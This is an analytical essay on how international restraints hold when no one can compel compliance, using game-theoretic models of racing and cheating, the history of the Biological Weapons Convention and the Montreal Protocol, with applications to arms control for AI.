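# Enforcing international restraints on biotechnology and AI when states and firms move at different speeds

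## How a restraint can hold when no one can compel compliance

A restraint on a technology is a decision or agreement not to develop, use or sell it, or to do so more slowly. Governments have renounced biological weapons and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, molecular biologists have halted experiments they thought too dangerous, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to stop work under certain conditions. Some restraints are unilateral, meaning that one state, firm or profession holds back with no matching promise from its rivals. Others are partial, binding only some of the actors able to develop the technology. Under nearly all restraints, the party that holds back gives up benefits now, and a rival that does not hold back may overtake it.

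Within a country, a judge can rule against someone who breaks a contract, and the police can enforce the ruling. States have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only when the states concerned have consented, and it has no force of its own to carry out its rulings. Enforcement between states therefore has a wider meaning than in domestic law. It covers anything that makes a party worse off for defecting, which means breaking or leaving a restraint to gain on those who keep it. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to join and keep, given what the others will do if it does not.

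A country that breaks an agreement can be made to suffer for it in several ways, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* In the Kissinger years, the United States and the Soviet Union linked issues so that misconduct on one could bring a penalty on another. The United States has also used its own statutes to punish breaches of fishery and wildlife agreements. With weapons, the usual threat is a reply in kind. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any one country broke it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre discuss this alongside James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that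 "unilateral restraint is rare." His evidence concerns conduct in war, which an enemy usually notices at once, whereas laboratory work in peacetime is much easier to hide.

Firms complicate matters further. Private industry and research organisations do most AI development, for instance, so a government that wants to keep its word has to control companies at home, and its rivals have to judge both whether it intends to comply and whether it can make its companies comply. Downs and colleagues describe two contrasting outcomes at sea. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, governments saw little reason to press their own fishermen to obey rules that other states would probably flout. Compliance among oil tankers was just as poor from 1954 to 1978, when the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge. Then governments changed the rule and required separate ballast tanks. A missing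 tank was much easier to find than a spill in mid-ocean, and a ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, at a cost of some $20,000 a day. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined arms control as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that serve to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it breaks out, and to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Under this definition, hostile states can cooperate as long as there is some outcome they both dislike. They do not need to share a motive. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union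 served disarmament, stability and national advantage.

### Temptation and mistrust

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each party. Suppose two rivals each choose between holding back and racing. Two sets of payoffs create quite different problems.

| What the rivals do | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
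| One races, the other holds back | 5 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 5 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not solve this, because a party certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 by racing. A penalty of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice.

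In the assurance game, a lone racer gets only 2, perhaps because the technology endangers its owner as well. Each party wants to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p and racing 2p + (1 − p), so a party holds back once p exceeds one half. If the payoff from being left behind alone is −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to five sixths. The parties need reassurance rather than penalties, and preparations to punish may even look like preparations to race. Confidence-building measures can provide that reassurance: they are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how, after the Cold War, many former advocates of legally binding treaties decided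 that joint projects and voluntary transparency could reduce nuclear dangers faster.

People can disagree about which game the parties are in. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They represent that view as a prisoners' dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They then argue that a race is more dangerous, and victory less complete, than its advocates suppose, and lower the payoffs to 3 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing. With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. For this to be a true assurance game, the payoff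 for racing alone would have to fall below 3, and whether the facts justify that depends on how dangerous the technology is to the winner.

### How long a cheat can go unanswered

Rivals usually deal with each other year after year, so each can base its conduct on what the other did before. Let T be a party's yearly payoff from cheating while its rival still holds back, C its yearly payoff when both hold back, and R its yearly payoff when both race, with T > C > R. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It is low when leaders are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last. The response delay k is the number of years the rival needs to detect cheating and respond. Suppose the rival responds by racing permanently.

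A party that keeps the restraint gets C every year, worth C/(1 − d) in today's terms. A party that cheats gets T for k years and R ever after, worth [T(1 − d^k) + R·d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the restraint is at least as good if C ≥ T − d^k(T − R), which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it goes unanswered for six years and 30.9 if it goes unanswered for seven. Cheating therefore becomes the better choice after about 6.6 years. This threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It drops to 3.1 years if d is 0.8, and to 2.1 years if the payoff from cheating is 11 instead of 5. It also drops to 2.1 years if the payoff from mutual racing is 2.5 instead of 1, because the threat of a race is weaker when racing does little harm.

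Detection is only part of the delay in responding to a violation. A defector benefits as much when its rival knows about the violation and does nothing as when the rival doesn't know. According to the historical work that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

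The condition makes restraint look easier to sustain than it is in other ways too. Permanent racing is the harshest reply available, and it deters only if the others would really carry it out, a problem central to the economist Scott Barrett's account of why states join environmental treaties or stay out. The condition also assumes that nobody mistakes an accident for a defection. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, but Lamberth and Scharre relate that German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin, and the Blitz followed. Finally, meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain, because a party that expects its rival to race regardless will still race. Repetition turns a prisoners' dilemma into something much like an assurance game, so the parties again need reassurance, even where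 the penalties are adequate.

This logic fails if a defector can gain a decisive lead before others respond. Suppose that m years of cheating give the defector a lead that no one can reverse, worth more than C every year from then on. If k is longer than m, the years at R never arrive. No value of d then makes the restraint hold, and patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient party puts more weight on a permanent gain. The response delay therefore has to be shorter than the response window, the time from the start of a secret defection until it is too late to answer it. That window may shrink as a technology matures.

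Advocates of an AGI race expect such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it because followers may catch up more cheaply than the leader advances, capable states can steal a model, and a state facing domination might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. They concede that none of this is conclusive, and AI that rapidly improves its own successors could widen a lead quickly. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, some strategic nuclear treaties rest partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis.

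### Where the payoffs come from

Scholars of international regimes study what shapes the payoffs that repeated-game models take as given. A regime is the set of shared rules, expectations and procedures that guide states' conduct on an issue, whether or not they are written into a treaty. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), Stephen Krasner argued that power, interests, norms, custom and knowledge help to produce a regime, which in turn affects what states do. Later scholars have largely grouped explanations of why rules last into those based on power, interests and shared beliefs.

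According to the power-based account, strong states write the rules and bear the burden of upholding them, and the rules decay when those states weaken or change their minds. The Cold War fits this account well enough. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control was easier then because only two superpowers had to agree and others could follow. Power also determines who gets the better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be willing to strike a deal before anyone can enforce it, and that each weighs the shared gain against its wish for the best bargain.

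Robert Keohane developed the interest-based account in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982). He argued that governments want regimes because standing rules and procedures make agreements easier to reach and provide information about what others are doing. In the condition above, a good regime shortens k. It can also outlive the dominance of the state that founded it, since maintaining an old regime is easier than building a new one.

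Explanations based on shared beliefs start with what governments think their interests are. If experts persuade them that a technology is dangerous to everyone, T falls and so does the temptation. But experts can also agree on something that requires little of anyone. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution, which many scholars admire as the work of a community of experts. Its parties reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

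### Whether good compliance needs enforcement

That example belongs to a long dispute about what makes states keep their promises. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that apparent breaches very often have causes other than calculated advantage. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the means to do what it promised, or economic and social conditions may change after the treaty is made. They reject strict compliance as the standard and propose a level that is acceptable given what the treaty protects. Their "managerial" remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness. They consider sanctions costly, hard to target and likely to set off rounds of retaliation.

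Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this tells us little. States tend to choose treaties they can keep without trouble, much as an orchestra that plays only easy pieces makes few mistakes. A more informative measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In an illustrative model of tariff cuts with a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

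Their historical evidence mostly supports the same conclusion, with some awkward exceptions. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) mostly froze missile launchers at existing numbers, and SALT II would have let each side's total of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Enforcement grew stronger as trade rules became more demanding. The World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objects, whereas its predecessor had authorised sanctions only once. But the treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep cuts with little formal enforcement. START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, reduced warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, but it also shows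 how much depends on judging what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. States can also expect punishment that a treaty's text does not provide for. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that this expectation helped some US–Soviet agreements to hold.

The naval treaties are harder for Chayes and Chayes to explain by ambiguity or incapacity. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent. Misreading a clause does not explain excesses that large. Domestic politics can also give leaders a motive to cheat that has nothing to do with ambiguity or incapacity. Downs and colleagues suggest that trade negotiators deliberately set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let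 a leader cheat when an industry at home presses hard. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they object that governments know little about how to bring such changes about on purpose.

### What inspection gives away

If the response delay matters so much, rivals ought simply to open their doors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they mostly refuse. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps its promise, can also reveal where a military base is weak or how to overthrow a government. In their model one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it, and then respond with war or by arming in turn. For a deal without inspectors to hold, the following must be true:

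d[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ dqG − c

Here q is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, m is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and c is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off the cheat is with new weapons than if caught and punished. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arms or war, and it is also the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward at risk, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

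If m is too low, the arming state can raise it by admitting inspectors. Monitoring must then reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow, no level of openness makes a deal possible.

The model also softens the point about decisive leads. If monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing except whether a party was complying, a deal could hold however large and sudden the gain from cheating. The monitoring state would detect cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, and just as quickly, so the deal would leave it no worse off. This result assumes that keeping the deal does not slow the response. A party that has disbanded its own programme to comply may respond more slowly than one that never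 made a deal, in which case the deal has left it worse off.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help topple Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany complied. Coe and Vaynman argue that limits on large warships succeeded because spies could verify them without inspectors. Yet the Japanese violations went undetected, perhaps because intelligence services could count ships more reliably than they could weigh them. New technology does not remove the trade-off. Small satellites and AI can help to monitor an agreement, but *Better Monitoring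 and Better Spying* (2021) warns that the same information may give a military advantage.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have since asked which technologies make the trade-off severe. They coded 24 technologies on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily states can tell military use from civilian use, and they need closer monitoring when it is low. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When a technology is highly integrated, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others. Some technologies changed category over time.

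Long-range rockets illustrate the first variable. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed, in large part because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and sites. The Americans therefore wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better monitoring from outside. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the differences between the missiles and the launchers, and both explanations may well be right. Military and civilian uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s armies and businesses both depended on space, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons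 failed.

States have more room to agree when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish or the technology is deeply integrated into the economy, but not both. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but states have let inspectors in because nuclear technology is separate from the rest of the economy and inspections reveal little else. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, so states could check compliance without inspectors. Agreements are scarcest where a technology is both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, a "dead zone" in which Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. They expect military AI to fall there too, and suggest that states regulate conduct, which others can observe, instead of possession. Their scoring is debatable, since the 1972 ban on biological weapons is a treaty within the dead zone and they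 count it as support for their argument because its verification is so weak. Their forecast for AI is not settled either, as Lamberth and Scharre think that limits on computing hardware might allow some verification even where software looks the same.

### Predictions that cases can test

These theories disagree often enough for a historical record to tell between them.

1. If the repeated-game condition is right, restraints last where others can detect and answer a defection before it pays, and fail where the answer comes late or would not hurt. A restraint that survives a long response delay despite a large prize for cheating counts against it.

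2. Where the parties are in an assurance game, breakdowns follow false alarms and misread signals. Notifications and visible acts of restraint should then do more good than new penalties.

3. Downs and colleagues expect penalties to grow as agreements demand more, and deep agreements without them to fail or go unsigned. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches cluster where wording is vague or governments lack means, and clarification and help cure them.

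4. States should accept inspectors for technologies that stand apart from the rest of the economy, and refuse them for technologies woven through it. In the dead zone they should sign little, or sign promises that nobody can check.

5. A restraint that depends on a powerful sponsor should weaken with the sponsor's lead or interest. One that rests on shared beliefs should survive a shift in power and give way when experts change their minds about the danger.

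6. Governments should hold firms to a restraint most reliably where they control something that firms cannot do without, as ports did for tanker owners. Where they control nothing of the kind, a firm's promise should weaken as its competitors draw level.

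## The biological weapons ban: a treaty without inspectors

The ban on biological weapons began with a unilateral decision by the United States. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines and detectors. In public he cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which might include global epidemics. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the period, the White House also hoped to ease the Senate's approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The subject had become an embarrassment because critics at home and abroad objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died near a nerve-gas testing ground in Utah in 1968.

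The Nixon administration did not think it was giving up much. Trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. But Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Nixon agreed, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Henry Kissinger, argued that perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy would only harm the United States. The same order kept chemical weapons as a deterrent, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Between 1971 and 1973 the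 Army destroyed its biological agents and the munitions filled with them, and part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, switched to cancer research.

### A ban defined by purpose

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and Nixon backed it. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban on chemical and biological weapons until 1971, then gave way. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It had 184 parties by the end of 2022, according to the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*. Israel had not joined, and Egypt and Syria had signed but not ratified it.

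Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment for delivering such agents in war. The article defines banned agents by purpose and does not list forbidden materials. Vaccine makers and hospital laboratories need many of the same microbes as a weapons programme, and any list would soon be out of date. Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the treaty's meetings, explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that it extends the ban to pathogens nobody has yet discovered. It would also cover a weapon made from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

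An inspector cannot prove a violation just by finding a microbe or a piece of equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant housing it is often full of unrelated trade secrets. Biotechnology therefore falls in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

The treaty also lacks inspectors because of how it was negotiated. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of the weapons, but the Soviet Union objected to outside investigators and the United States did not insist. The United States had already renounced the weapons and expected a Soviet violation to yield little military benefit. For the United States, the convention had no depth as Downs and colleagues define it, because it required no change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the result "a gentleman's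 agreement with diplomatic trappings." Since 1987 the parties have been expected to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for decades fewer than half did. A support office with a handful of staff collects the declarations and has no power to check them.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official copies. Within about two years of signing, its leaders created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that expanded the army's existing weapons work. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, put its staff at about 30,000 in the 1980s, and that of the whole programme, including the military laboratories and other ministries, at some 60,000.

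There were several motives for the Soviet programme. Leading biologists wanted money for molecular biology, which the generals could provide. Many officials also thought the American renunciation was a trick. By his own account, Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme. The assurance game describes this kind of mistrust, and an earlier tour might have eased it. But mistrust hardly explains the size of the Soviet effort, since a state that only wanted a hedge against American cheating could have managed with far less.

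Western governments had suspicions but could not prove them. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States demanded an explanation in March 1980, during the first review conference of the treaty's parties. Western experts argued over the evidence for years, and some, including Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip that had been downwind of a military compound on a single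 day.

Proof came from Pasechnik's defection, seventeen years after the treaty was signed, and from Yeltsin's admission three years later, after a change of regime. Even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city had not settled the matter, because the government that caused it also controlled the hospital records and access to the site.

Even when other governments knew the truth, they imposed little penalty. After 1989 the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms treaties. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits that would include military laboratories. The three governments disagreed about reciprocal access, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s before any outsider had entered the Russian military sites. The United States has said in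 its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Complaints to the Security Council

A party that suspects another can first ask for consultations under Article V. If these fail, it can lodge a complaint, with evidence, with the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council then decides whether to investigate, and all parties have promised to cooperate if it does. An investigation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France). The United States never lodged a complaint over Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons without the Council's approval, but not their alleged development.

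No state used Article VI until October 2022. After invading Ukraine that February, Russia had claimed that Ukraine and the United States were running secret weapons laboratories there. After consultations in Geneva ended without agreement, Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of all its members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The Tiroler Tageszeitung reported that Russia had produced no evidence in the Council and that no sign of such laboratories had emerged.

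The proposal received only two votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto. But if all ten abstainers had supported Russia, any one of the three opposing votes would still have blocked it. A permanent member could just as easily veto a well-founded complaint against itself or an ally. The veto also leaves a wrongly accused state with no neutral body that can clear it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

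From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add verification to the treaty. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, asked for clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations when its member governments approved.

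On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States would not accept the text, even with amendments. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a determined cheat. He also said it would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets, and might weaken Western controls on exports of sensitive biological equipment.

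Supporters replied that the protocol would have made cheating riskier and more expensive, because a cheat would have had to submit false declarations and keep the story consistent through visits and questions. Nobody, they said, had expected it to prove a country innocent. The draft let host governments limit what visitors saw, and inspectors under the 1997 chemical weapons treaty were already working in American commercial plants. As for the protocol's weakness, the United States and its drug industry had themselves pressed for less intrusive visits.

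That last reply is strong, but the American objections were compatible, despite some critics' claims that they contradicted each other. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an inspection can reveal too little to catch a cheat while still exposing more than the host will accept. Iraq offers some evidence for both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider access than the protocol would have granted, yet they took four years to force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. They succeeded by tracing imports that the government could not explain. The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed American biodefence projects that other governments could easily have taken for offensive work.

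Daley attributes the collapse to ordinary political disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls, which were harder to settle because of the nature of the technology. The other parties could have adopted a protocol among themselves, but they were unwilling to do so without the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group with sixty days of meetings over four years. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block it. It planned to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document, and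 they have only five meeting days left, from 7 to 11 December, before the next review conference in 2027.

Under the draft, the 2027 conference would set up another group to discuss possible verification measures, so even a successful outcome would not create inspectors. In February the United States wanted that group to focus on the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted it to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Delegates also disagreed about whether every measure must be legally binding, and in August the United States questioned the draft's language on this. By the end of the August session, delegates had settled almost all of the list of topics for the new group.

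Export controls have been more difficult, as they were in 2001. Importing countries want to be able to challenge licence refusals, and exporting countries want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the question as still deeply contested. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected to the draft's general direction, although the United States has also stood alone on several points. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process could implode. Some delegates already talk privately of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The working group's chairman worries instead that the 2027 conference might only start a process whose results would have to wait for the next one in 2032.

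In September 2025 it had briefly seemed that Washington might take the lead. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes the speech and what followed in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published in The Trench. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the December talks. Instead it held a lunchtime event where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He didn't mention verification until the last paragraph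 of his remarks, and he didn't connect it with AI.

Better software would not have removed the main obstacle, which is that the parties have not agreed to a verification regime. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that AI could help the parties compare and interpret information but cannot supply such a regime without their agreement.

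### Safe cheating or useless weapons

The ban may have failed because cheating was safe. The repeated-game condition supports this reading. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a response delay of seventeen years, restraint is the better choice only if the yearly gain from cheating is less than about a fifth of what a party would lose each year in an open race. Even this overstates the incentive to comply, because the condition assumes that the others eventually race too. The United States did not return to biological weapons after Sverdlovsk, after Pasechnik's defection or after Yeltsin's admission. If no one will ever race in response or impose some other penalty, the condition reduces to C ≥ T, and a state complies only if it would rather not have the weapons anyway. Like the Soviet Union, South Africa preferred to have them, and it began a secret programme in the early 1980s after ratifying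 the treaty in 1975.

The same arithmetic also supports the opposite reading, because many more states should have cheated if cheating was so safe. Some may have escaped notice, but CBW Events describes the limited spread of biological weapons as an "underlying success", since commentators had feared wider spread for half a century. For most governments, then, T was probably no higher than C. Biological weapons are hard to control and may infect the user's own population. States with nuclear weapons have a more reliable deterrent, and most others have no enemy against whom biological weapons would be useful.

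The usefulness of biological weapons depended partly on who was judging it. The Soviet Union built the largest programme of all despite being a nuclear superpower, and the judges there included generals and scientists whose budgets grew with the programme. Elsewhere, the convention probably deserves some credit for making the weapons less valuable. A government that has promised not to own a weapon must hide any it keeps, and it can hardly deter an enemy with something it denies having. It must also recruit scientists for work that their profession condemns.

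On balance, states that comply do so more because the weapons have little value to them than because they fear being caught, so the ban is vulnerable to changes in the technology. If biological weapons became easier to control or aim, T would rise, and the treaty has no inspectors or automatic penalties to offset this. At the August session, the working group's chairman cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The general purpose criterion forbids making such viruses for weapons, but the parties have no agreed way to find out whether anyone is doing so.

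## The Montreal Protocol: different deadlines in one treaty

In 1974 a scientific paper first explored the risk that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so one country's emissions harm all the others. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited five CFCs and three related gases called halons. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reported that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent and that scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its natural level by 2050.

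The first obligations were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, and then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent below it from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports.

### Four features that depend on each other

The treaty could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven governments, representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, ratified it. A government that ratified early therefore did not risk making the cuts while its main competitors stayed out. The list of ratifications in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) suggests that some governments coordinated their timing. The European Economic Community and seven of its members all deposited their ratifications on 16 December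 1988, two weeks before the start date.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. They could not exceed that amount during the delay, and afterwards they had to make the same percentage cuts as everyone else. Industrial countries could slightly exceed their own production limits to supply developing countries, which then had less reason to build their own factories. Apart from the ten-year delay for developing countries, a state that joined late had to accept every obligation then in force immediately, so it could not get an easier schedule by waiting.

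The 1987 text promised developing countries technical help but no fixed sum of money. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

The treaty also restricted trade with non-parties. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, and a ban on products containing them was to follow. From 1993 developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and an industrial country's exports to non-parties counted towards its own consumption limit. The parties could exempt a non-party that met the same limits and reported its data, so the restrictions penalised states more for their conduct than for refusing to sign.

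Each feature made up for a weakness in the others. Without trade limits, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to those inside, a problem economists call leakage. Trade limits alone would have threatened poor countries with exclusion unless they paid for a problem that rich countries had largely caused. Barrett warns that blunt trade penalties lack legitimacy when they enforce an unfair agreement, and may start a trade war. The grace period and the fund made the agreement fairer.

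The parties could also tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption could bind all parties. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the worldwide deadline was 2010. Falkner (2005) regards the 1987 agreement as only a partial solution, which these later changes transformed.

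### When joining pays

According to Scott Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties, a treaty must attract members, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially, all at the same time. Achieving one of these usually makes another harder. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting for their forests before they would ratify. Meeting their demands increased participation but reduced what the treaty achieved.

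Kyoto also relied on violators to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one. Under Montreal, other countries impose the penalty, and they have reason to, because the trade ban protects them against leakage. Barrett argues that this made the threat credible enough that the parties never had to carry it out.

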